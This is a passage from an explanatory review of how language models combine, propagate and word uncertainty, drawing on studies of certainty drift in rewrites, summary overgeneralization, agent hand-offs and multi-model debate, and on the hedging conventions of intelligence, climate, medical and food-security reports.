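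The tests covered 30 pairs of open models on science questions, yes/no questions about a text, and judgments about stance and hate speech. The best-fitting discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two confidences of 80% combine to give 86%. For the main version of the method, the discount reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.0 to 5.5 percentage points when confidence came from the probability of the models' text, and from 11.2 to 6.3 points when the models rated themselves.

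The discount didn't change any answers, and it barely affected how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Combining the models improved that separation. The combined confidence did better than the stronger single model's confidence in all 30 pairs with text probabilities, and in 26 with self-ratings. Accuracy changed little on most tasks.

Multiplying by 0.65 would correct overconfidence from any cause, so the discount doesn't prove how much evidence the models shared. The rule for replacing answers could be one cause, since it favors answers whose confidence rose too far by chance.

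The agreement formula also suits yes/no questions better than multiple choice. If two models are each 40% confident in the same answer out of four, the formula gives a combined confidence of 31%. The correct figure is 57% if their evidence is independent and their errors are spread evenly over the other three answers. It is higher because two models that are both wrong will usually choose different answers.

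The models in this test had 3 to 32 billion parameters and debated for only one round. Stronger models, or groups of three or more, would need a separate discount.

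## How certainty is lost in rewriting and hand-offs

After combining its inputs properly, the model estimates 114.6 flu admissions, with a standard deviation of 12.9 and an 87% chance that admissions exceed 100. The health officer may never see those numbers. One model might write them up, another might shorten the write-up for a morning briefing, and a third might plan staffing from the briefing. Each step can change the stated confidence even though the evidence stays the same.

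### One rewrite

Belem and colleagues measured how often a single rewrite changes how certain a text sounds. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences for containing a hedge such as "suggests". The models also rewrote the scientific findings as New York Times-style news and the radiology findings in plain language for patients.

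GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with its original, without knowing which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which text expressed the main finding with more certainty. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if the two ratings favored different texts. These ratings are the proxy that correlated at 0.47 with the human consensus. The people who checked the proxy often disagreed with one another, scoring only about 0.25 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results are therefore more reliable as averages than as judgments of single sentences.

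The table shows the share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
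| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the science sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on radiology.

If most of the originals were tentative, that alone could produce this pattern, because a tentative sentence has more room to become certain than a confident one. To check, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident originals. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. A model's belief about a finding had almost no correlation with how it changed the finding's certainty, so the models weren't just strengthening claims they already believed.

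The news rewrites did worst partly because of the style of science journalism. Claude Haiku and Gemini switched to phrases like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original "We find". Human journalists writing about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, far less often than any of the models. This comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists may have had information beyond the original sentence.

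Larger models also changed certainty, but not always upwards. When rewriting science findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of them and raised it in 31.7%. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1% but raised only 15.1%, so it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased radiology sentences, it changed the certainty of 19.0%, mostly upwards (16.2%). A fixed discount for text that a model has rewritten would therefore be wrong for some combinations of model and task.

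The researchers also tested the models on whole documents, including 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This test is closer to what a summarizing model does, but the researchers did not check the document-level judgments about certainty against people's.

### Repeated rewriting, prompts and decoding

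Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. In the science texts, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. In the radiology texts, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept rising, from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

If every rewrite had an independent 20% chance of raising the certainty and nothing lowered it again, 67% of the texts would sound more certain after five rewrites. The actual figure was lower, so the first rewrite probably changes the sentences that are easiest to change. Radiology reports may be more prone to losing hedges repeatedly because they contained more of them, with 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the science sentences.

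To prevent the changes on the science tasks, the researchers added three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't shift the certainty. Together, these reduced the share of changed paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1% and of changed news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common. That helps someone averaging over thousands of summaries, but not a patient with one report, who still doesn't know whether its certainty has changed.

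Making the models less random didn't help. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, favouring likelier words. When the researchers made the models always choose the likeliest word, the models changed the certainty 9% to 20% more, mostly upwards. The bias therefore comes from the wording the models rate likeliest, not from chance. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change the certainty. Their own metric could be used for the comparison.

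### Claims that become broader

A summary can keep every hedge and still overstate a finding by applying it to more people, doses or periods than the researchers studied. "The drug works in young people" is less likely to be true than "the drug worked in young people over 26 weeks at these two doses", so a summary that makes the broader claim should express less confidence.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The researchers classed a text's conclusions as generalized if any of them had at least one of three features:

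- It described a whole category without a quantity or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported results in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

A summary overgeneralized if it contained such a conclusion and the original text did not. For example, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the trial's conclusion.

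The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a generalized conclusion. The last column is for a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

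Overall, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. The effect varied a lot between models, with DeepSeek getting much worse and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly better. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

For a human comparison, they used 100 full-length medical articles that experts had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalized conclusion. The odds that a summary by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, 83% of the models' summaries would have. But these experts were specialists writing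 for other specialists, and a university press office might well generalize more. The comparison also left out Claude, the model family that stayed closest to the originals.

Some broadening is normal in a summary, since readers want to know what a result means for them, not only what happened to the participants. The researchers accept this, and they didn't assess whether the evidence supported the broader claims. Their definition of overgeneralization also covers changes that few readers would notice. For example, one abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which counted as an overgeneralization.

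The more serious changes were much rarer, at least in the four older models. With a plain request, 5% to 21.5% of their summaries changed a result from past to present tense, but only 1.5% to 3% turned a description into a recommendation. The overall rates therefore reflect how models write more than how often they mislead anyone, although the dulaglutide summary would be a problem under any definition.

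In this study, lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is) from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect for certainty. The two studies measured different properties in different models, so developers would need to test the setting on their own task.

### Judgments built on judgments

Intelligence analysts had this problem long before language models did. In 2005, a US commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on why American agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. One fault was "layering", in which analysts build a new judgment on an earlier one and leave out the doubts about the earlier one.

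The case for chemical weapons relied heavily on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at suspected weapons sites. Analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from the movement that it was making them again. If the trucks had an ordinary purpose, both conclusions lost most of their support. The commission also criticized the daily briefings for senior officials. Their striking headlines and constant repetition made a few sources look like many.

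If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Writers who treat each premise as settled before moving to the next might report 90%, which is their confidence in the last premise alone. For all five to have a 90% chance of being true, each would have to be about 98% likely.

The 59% depends on the premises being independent. With the same five probabilities, the chance that all the premises are true could be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if they are always false together. A conclusion can also be true when one of its premises is false. If this one is true 30% of the time when at least one premise is false, its probability is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.3, or 71%.

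Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent can be well calibrated at every step but badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence at each of two steps and is right 80% of the time at each. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 64% chance that both steps are right, but the true figure is 80% if its errors always coincide and 60% if they never do.

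Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

### What a single score leaves out

If the first model passes on only "admissions are above 100", the next model receives no probability and may treat the statement as certain. Passing on "87%" is better, but it still omits information that later steps need.

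Suppose a fresh official count then arrives, showing 95 admissions with an sd of 5. A model that has both the estimate of 114.6 and its sd of 12.9 can combine that estimate with the new count, weighting each by its precision. The result is 97.6 with an sd of 4.7, which means a 30% chance that admissions exceed 100.

A model that has only the 87% can't do this. It might calculate that the new count alone gives a 16% chance, then multiply the odds as if the two figures were independent evidence about a yes-or-no fact. That gives 56%, when the correct probability is below 50%. The 87% doesn't show that the earlier estimate was imprecise, so the model gives that estimate too much weight relative to the precise new count.

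The 87% also doesn't show which evidence it already includes. If the next model finds one of the news reports and adds it, it will count the hospital statement twice and raise the probability to 96%.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe a case in which confidence scores are useless even when they are exactly right. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it sees. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

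A larger version of the test used 60 pairs of orders and products, where a match also depended on capacity and temperature. When the agents reported only their probabilities and a program pooled them, the result was correct in 44 of 60 cases for all three models. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a final model, it was correct in all 60. Better calibration wouldn't have eliminated the difference, because two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities.

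Scores are enough when each agent's private evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Chu and Shen tested this with three agents that each had a private sensor reading and all saw the same inspection of a machine. A program could recover the exact probability from their reports, as long as it counted the shared inspection only once.

Suppose three agents each combine the same inspection with a different sensor. The inspection alone puts the chance of a fault at 80%, and the sensors, which are each right 70% of the time, all indicate a fault. Each agent should then report about 90%. Multiplying the odds from the three reports counts the inspection three times and gives 99.9%, while counting it once gives 98%.

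Passing on everything can also lead to errors. In another test, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of what to do for each code. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent its code and the second replied with the right entry. They answered 74 correctly when the second agent instead sent as much of the manual as would fit. A compact encoding removed that difference for small manuals. But when Qwen3.5-27B received a complete manual of 1,024 entries, it still got 3 of 25 questions wrong until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

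These were artificial tasks with small open models, but the flu example needs only a short note with the estimate, its sd, the date it applies to and the three sources behind it. A model that reads the note a week later can use the date to add another week's drift. This raises the variance by 100 and the sd to 16.3, and lowers the chance that admissions exceed 100 from 87% to 81%.

### UProp: measuring what a step inherits

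An AI agent often takes many steps to reach an answer, such as searching, opening files and running commands. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty at each step into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + uncertainty inherited from them

If an agent picks one of two files at random, and each file leads it to a firm but different answer, its last step will look certain whichever file it opened. Over many runs, though, its answers will split evenly. All of that uncertainty comes from the choice of file, so a method that examines only the last step will miss it.

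UProp runs the task ten times and samples ten possible decisions at each step. It measures the step's own uncertainty from the probabilities the model gives those decisions. To estimate the uncertainty a step inherits from earlier ones, it checks how much the alternatives at those earlier steps differed from the decision the agent took. If they were all alike, the later step inherits little uncertainty. The result is a single score for the run, adjusted for the number of steps.

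The score isn't a probability, so Duan and colleagues tested how well it ranks answers. They measured how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where guessing gives 50%. On tasks that involved operating a computer, UProp averaged 77.1% over five models, compared with 74.8% for the best method that averaged the uncertainty of each step. On questions that required several facts, the figures were 62.8% and 59.3%.

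Removing the inherited part lowered the result on the computer tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, so it carries useful information. The overall gain is still small for a method that needs so many samples. UProp also measures only how much the model's decisions vary, so it misses mistakes the model makes on every run.

### LProp: passing on the rival answers

UProp can flag a doubtful answer but not correct it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, instead pass on the competing answers so that a later step can change its mind. The first model supplies a list of candidate answers. Each has a weight for how well supported it is, along with a compressed record of the model's internal activity. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights. In its general form, the update is

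new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from new evidence] × correction

where α is how much to rely on the new evidence and the correction is specific to each candidate. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if the inherited weights are 70% for "yes" and 30% for "no", the new evidence gives 20% and 80%, α is 0.5 and there is no correction, the result is 45% and 55%. The answer changes to "no". LProp outputs the answer with the largest weight, and its uncertainty is 1 minus that weight.

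Shi and colleagues tested two open models on four sets of questions, giving part of the evidence to the first step and the rest to the next. In all eight combinations of model and question set, LProp gave the best answers and was best at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. For Qwen3-8B on yes/no questions about a text, its answers scored 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for the next best method. It ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79.6% of the time, compared with 70.4%. It also used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average.

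Versions that passed on only probabilities, or a text summary of up to 128 tokens, corrected fewer of the first step's errors. This fits Chu and Shen's finding that even good probabilities can leave out information the next step needs.

UProp's ranking results here were between 45% and 65%, much worse than in its original tests. The comparison with LProp isn't entirely fair, because Shi and colleagues trained LProp on questions of each type, while UProp needs no such training. The staged hand-offs also differ from the long runs that UProp was designed for.

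LProp's main practical limit is that it needs access to a model's internal states, which companies that sell access only through a text interface don't provide. It also has to be refitted for each model.

### Confidence for each claim in a report

Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, attach confidence to individual claims. Their system plans the sections of a report on a given topic and turns each into specific questions. A research model then searches and reads, updating a confidence score after each step. A writing model uses the results to finish the report.

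On a set of difficult search questions, the research model scored 0.34 on a normalized measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better. Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, scored 0.36, so the gain is small, and the remaining error is large. Yuan and colleagues also claim that their method increases users' trust, but their main experiments measure calibration, accuracy and report quality, not trust.

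One of their own examples shows how such a score can rise without new evidence. The system was researching the investor Duan Yongping, and a search returned a one-sentence extract listing his three principles. Its confidence was 3. It then opened the page, which contained only the same sentence, and its confidence rose to 8.

The writing model composes the introduction and conclusion from the collected research, and the paper also describes no step that combines the claims' scores into a score for the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on five claims, the reader has to work out how confident to be in it.

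Calibration can also depend on when an agent is asked for its confidence. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had search agents state their confidence after each search and again after answering. They tested four versions of a small Qwen model on eight sets of questions. In every version, confidence stated after the last search, just before the answer, was better calibrated than confidence stated after the answer, although the agent had seen no new evidence in between.

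The later confidence figure seems to depend largely on the earlier one. When the researchers altered the model's internal state where it had stated the earlier confidence, the later confidence changed by up to 0.36 points on a one-digit scale. Altering the state at the end of the answer changed the later confidence by at most 0.07 points. A developer who wants the model's confidence in a headline should therefore try asking for it before the model writes the headline.

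### When models discuss their answers

In some systems, several models exchange judgments before settling on an answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models. In most tasks, the models first answered separately and stated their confidence. They then saw one another's answers, explanations and confidence, and could revise their own for up to five rounds.

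As the models debated, they became more confident even when their answers were wrong. Pitre and colleagues therefore advise against relying on stated confidence alone to decide which model to trust or when to stop the debate. Agreement after the first round is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because the models have seen one another's answers.

Debate improved accuracy. On six sets of questions, the first majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and about a third of those ended with the right answer. When the first majority had the right answer, the group abandoned it only about 9% of the time. But in 13.5% of all debates, a minority of models started with the right answer and was overruled. Such a minority changed the group's answer in only 5.8% of all debates.

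Reasoning mistakes occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. Agreeing too early was much more common in the failed debates (71% compared with 20%), as was sticking with a wrong framing after a correction (60% compared with 8%). The prompt used to label the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, which probably widened these gaps but, given their size, is unlikely to explain them fully.

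On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, giving the models access to relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three models to seven made no significant difference.

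## Wording the headline so that readers take away the right confidence

Finally, the model reports to the health officer, who will read a sentence or two about flu admissions and then decide what to do. The model can state its result, an 87% chance that admissions exceed 100, in at least five ways.

| Form | Flu headline | What the officer can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Admissions are above 100. | That there is any doubt |
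| Hedging word | Admissions are probably above 100. | Whether the chance is 55% or 95% |
| Probability | There is an 87% chance that admissions are above 100. | How far above they might be, and how good the evidence is |
| Range | Admissions are between 89 and 140 (95% range). | How likely they are to be above 100 |
| Two-part statement | There is an 87% chance that admissions are above 100. The evidence is limited, and the last official count is five weeks old. | How far above they might be |

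The range seems to convey less confidence than the probability, although both come from the same estimate. Because the range extends below 100, a hurried reader might conclude that the evidence can't settle the question.

If a headline gives only the probability of exceeding a threshold, readers can't tell how likely a much higher number is. Suppose one city's best estimate is 101 admissions with a standard deviation of 4, and another's is 106 with a standard deviation of 24. The chance of exceeding 100 is 60% in both. But the chance of exceeding 130 is practically zero in the first city and 16% in the second, so the officer in the second city should also plan for a surge.

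### When 60% is a reason to wait

The strength of the evidence matters most when the reader can gather more evidence. Suppose an officer must decide whether to open a ward next week. Opening an unneeded ward or failing to open a needed one would cost $40,000. She reads that there is a 60% chance the ward will be needed.

In the first case, the 60% comes from years of records, which show that admissions passed 100 in 60% of similar weeks. Opening the ward has an expected loss of 0.4 × $40,000 = $16,000, compared with $24,000 for keeping it closed. One more week of records would hardly change the 60%, so she should open the ward now.

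In the second case, the 60% comes from an old count and a rumor. A fresh count would move it to either 95% or 25%, with equal probability. She would open the ward at 95%, with an expected loss of $2,000, and keep it closed at 25%, with an expected loss of $10,000. The average is $6,000, which is $10,000 less than her expected loss without the fresh count. If she has time to get one for less than $10,000, she should do so before deciding.

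A model that reads the headline also needs to be told how much evidence is behind it. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues took cases where a model gave nearly the same estimate from a list of 64 tosses as from the totals alone, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. The two estimates should have moved equally far, but did so in only one of six models. In four models, the estimate from the totals moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the list moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the totals.

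Reporting a probability without the evidence behind it gave even less consistent results. When the prompt gave a source's probability for heads, one model didn't revise it after 16 new tosses. The other five treated it as worth from 11 to 288 tosses. Some newer models handle totals better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses about the right weight whether they saw a total or the full list, while GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

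No standard correction can fix these errors because they go in both directions. A writer can at least state what the evidence is and how old it is, so a careful reader doesn't have to guess.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

American intelligence analysts have struggled with this for decades. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA article. By the early 2000s, analysts often stated confidence levels instead, but without defining them. The National Intelligence University gives the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs as an example.

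The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must give both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. They choose the likelihood from seven levels with fixed probability ranges. To avoid confusion, they may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which rules out phrases like "low confidence that an attack is very likely."

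Analysts should also describe how old and how credible their sources are, label their assumptions, and say what developments would change the judgment. But the directive doesn't set a minimum level of evidence for using a likelihood term. An analyst with poor sources can still write "very likely", as long as they state in a separate sentence that their confidence is low.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets firmer limits for its authors. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) has them rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they can give a confidence level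 or a probability. In cases between these, they do so only when possible.

Under the guidance, authors also choose the most informative form that the evidence supports. If they know only whether a quantity is rising or falling, they explain why and give a confidence level if they can. With better evidence they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, then a full distribution. A probability should normally rest on high or very high confidence. "About as likely as not" means a probability of 33% to 66%, and authors must not use it to mean that they don't know.

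The two institutions use some of the same words for different probabilities.

| Probability | ODNI term | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Likely (55–80%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 87% | Very likely (80–95%) | Likely (66–100%) |

A model that has read both kinds of report could therefore use "likely" in either sense. Putting the number next to the word removes the ambiguity.

An intelligence analyst following the ODNI approach could report the flu result as "very likely", with low confidence. IPCC authors would probably call the evidence limited and leave out the 87%. The ODNI approach suits the officer better because she has to decide about the ward, and without a probability from the model, she will have to make up her own. Leaving out the probability is sensible when it would be little more than a guess, but the flu estimate has a defensible calculation behind it.

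The two-part statement can lead readers to count the same weaknesses twice. The 87% already allows for the age of the count and the looseness of the proxy, but a reader who sees "87%, low confidence" might discount it again, to 70% or so. The second part should therefore make clear that the probability already includes these problems, and then describe what could still change it.

### Weaker verbs for weaker evidence

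GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, builds the strength of the evidence into the verb. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard wording:

- High certainty: the treatment reduces the risk.
- Moderate certainty: it probably reduces the risk.
- Low certainty: it may reduce the risk.
- Very low certainty: its effects are very uncertain.

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high certainty rating, and evidence from other studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, indirectness or likely publication bias, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* explains that the lower the rating, the more likely further research is to change the estimate.

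Indirectness covers proxies and some kinds of staleness. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) define it as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence, whether in the patients, the treatment, the comparison or the outcome. Among outcome mismatches, surrogate outcomes concern them most. *Clinical Evidence on the Health Effects of Aristotelia chilensis (Maqui Berry) Supplementation* applied this rule by lowering the certainty rating when measures such as blood sugar markers stood in for disease or long-term benefit. It rated none of its outcomes as high certainty.

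Reviewers lower the rating for a mismatch only when they judge it likely enough that the treatment's effect would differ substantially. Guyatt and colleagues say that a difference in patients' age or ethnic background usually isn't enough, because such differences seldom change a treatment's relative effect. A model that added a caveat for every difference between the studies and the question would be more cautious than the experts.

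Covid treatments show how GRADE handles stale evidence. In trials from 2020 and 2021, the antibody drug sotrovimab and a combination of two other antibodies reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The part of the virus that these antibodies attach to then changed in the omicron variant. Nobody had tested the drugs in patients with the new variants, but laboratory studies showed that they neutralized the virus much less well. The guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. A headline that only changed "reduces deaths" to "may reduce deaths" would have left readers with the wrong advice.

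A headline about the heart drugs later tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial would have had the same problem. Lowering the rating by one level for the surrogate would have produced "probably reduces deaths", and by two levels, "may reduce deaths". Both wordings suggest a benefit, but the headline should have said that the effect on deaths was unknown.

Good indirect evidence can also be better than poor direct evidence. Direct studies gave reviewers only very low-certainty evidence on whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than tissue valves in dialysis patients. Because mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, the reviewers turned to five randomized trials of one such drug, warfarin, in other patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin as with a placebo. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate certainty, even after lowering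 the rating because it was indirect.

### Withholding the number

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) rates hunger in an area from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (catastrophe or famine). Analysts using its technical manual score each piece of evidence on how sound its method is and how current it is.

| | Current evidence | Evidence inferred from earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Good method | R2 (reliable) | R1+ (somewhat reliable) |
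| Limited method | R1+ | R1− |

For example, a survey that samples at least 25 clusters of households counts as a good method, while one with five clusters and 90 observations counts as limited. Data count as current if they come from the current season. Surveys from the past six months can still be used, but only to infer present conditions.

These scores determine what analysts can publish. The lowest acceptable level of evidence requires one direct R1+ measure of food consumption or of how people are changing their livelihoods to cope, plus four other pieces of evidence. At that level, analysts can state which phase an area is in but can't publish how many people are in each phase. The highest level requires two direct R2 measures and six other pieces of evidence. No amount of indirect evidence, such as rainfall or prices, can replace the direct measures.

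The age limits suit hunger data better than flu data. Under the IPC rule, a five-week-old flu count from the same season would count as current, although five weeks of drift raised the count's standard deviation from 5 to 23. Anyone who borrows the grid needs to set its age limits by how fast the target changes. The grid also doesn't score shared origin, so its scores wouldn't show that two news reports repeat the same hospital statement.

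Analysts still need to use judgment about a proxy, even when they have scores. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44% of households had a poor score on a measure of what they ate. An area's phase is the most severe one that affects at least 20% of its people, so this figure alone suggested phase 4 or worse. But 13% had a poor score even in a normal year, and the analysts thought the measure exaggerated the problem because people there traditionally eat mostly cereals and vegetables. Fewer than 10% of households were using emergency measures to cope, and the team chose phase 3.

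A strict evidence rule can also prevent a warning when it matters most, because war or blocked roads may stop anyone from collecting data. The IPC therefore added a "Famine Likely" label. According to BusinessDay, it applies when conditions prevent analysts from gathering enough evidence to classify a famine, but the available information points to one. A model needs a similar option, so that missing data don't lead it to report that nothing is wrong.

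### How readers interpret hedges

Readers can confuse the parts of a two-part statement. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1 of its list of carcinogens. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, attribute much of the resulting alarm to the agency's failure to make clear that the group reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk.

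Hedging words are vague even when readers understand what they refer to. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had a model write answers with hedges in seven languages. Native speakers gave lower and upper limits for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was. The limits were on average 23 percentage points apart in English and 29 in Hindi.

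Those are the ranges individual readers gave, and readers also disagreed with one another. The study probably understates the disagreement, because it excluded people whose answers for very strong or very weak hedges were far from what the researchers expected.

Japanese speakers gave lower figures for strongly worded answers than speakers of the other six languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures for the most weakly worded ones. The answers weren't translations of one another, so some of these differences may come from the phrases the model chose. Still, a developer who chooses hedges for English summaries shouldn't assume they will work in Japanese.

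Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. They also note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures.

Hedges may also fail to lower readers' trust enough. Terranova and colleagues cite *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that users may overestimate a model's confidence even when it expresses doubt in words. Terranova and colleagues' own study measured how confident the AI seemed, not whether people relied on its answers.

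### Whether models' hedges track their confidence

A model could use "perhaps" differently from most people and still be informative, if it used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated each model's confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling, then calculated the average confidence for each hedge.

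Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. With averages from a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. A user who learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" conveys on history questions might therefore misread it on medical ones.

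Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but that isn't necessarily a good sign. Its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so the confidence was easy to predict and the choice of hedge was almost meaningless.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but much of this consistency came from including sentences with no hedge in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. Liu and Cohan measured confidence by the model's agreement with itself, so their results can't show whether the hedges match the quality of the evidence.

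Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested something closer to the two-part statement. They gave nine models 100 simulated forecasts, each a list of estimates for the chance of an event such as a flood. For each forecast, the models chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. A perfect score was 1, and a model lost points for putting terms in the wrong order or leaving some unused.

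GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. Models mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the spread of the estimates. Giving them the exact parameters of each forecast didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

The test penalized cautious models, though. Even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model that never called one "completely uncertain" lost points for a reasonable choice. When the researchers scored the models against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57, which is still much worse than its score on likelihood. A developer who wants a two-part headline should probably have software choose the second part using a fixed rule, as the food-security analysts do.

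### Rewriting an answer to a set confidence

Another approach is to let the model write freely and then correct how sure it sounds. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, first estimate how confident an answer would seem to readers. They adjust that figure using questions with known answers:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + b

If w is 1 and b is −1.1, for example, the odds are divided by three, so an answer that sounds 90% sure (9 to 1) should sound 75% sure (3 to 1). The system then looks up hedging phrases that match the new figure, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

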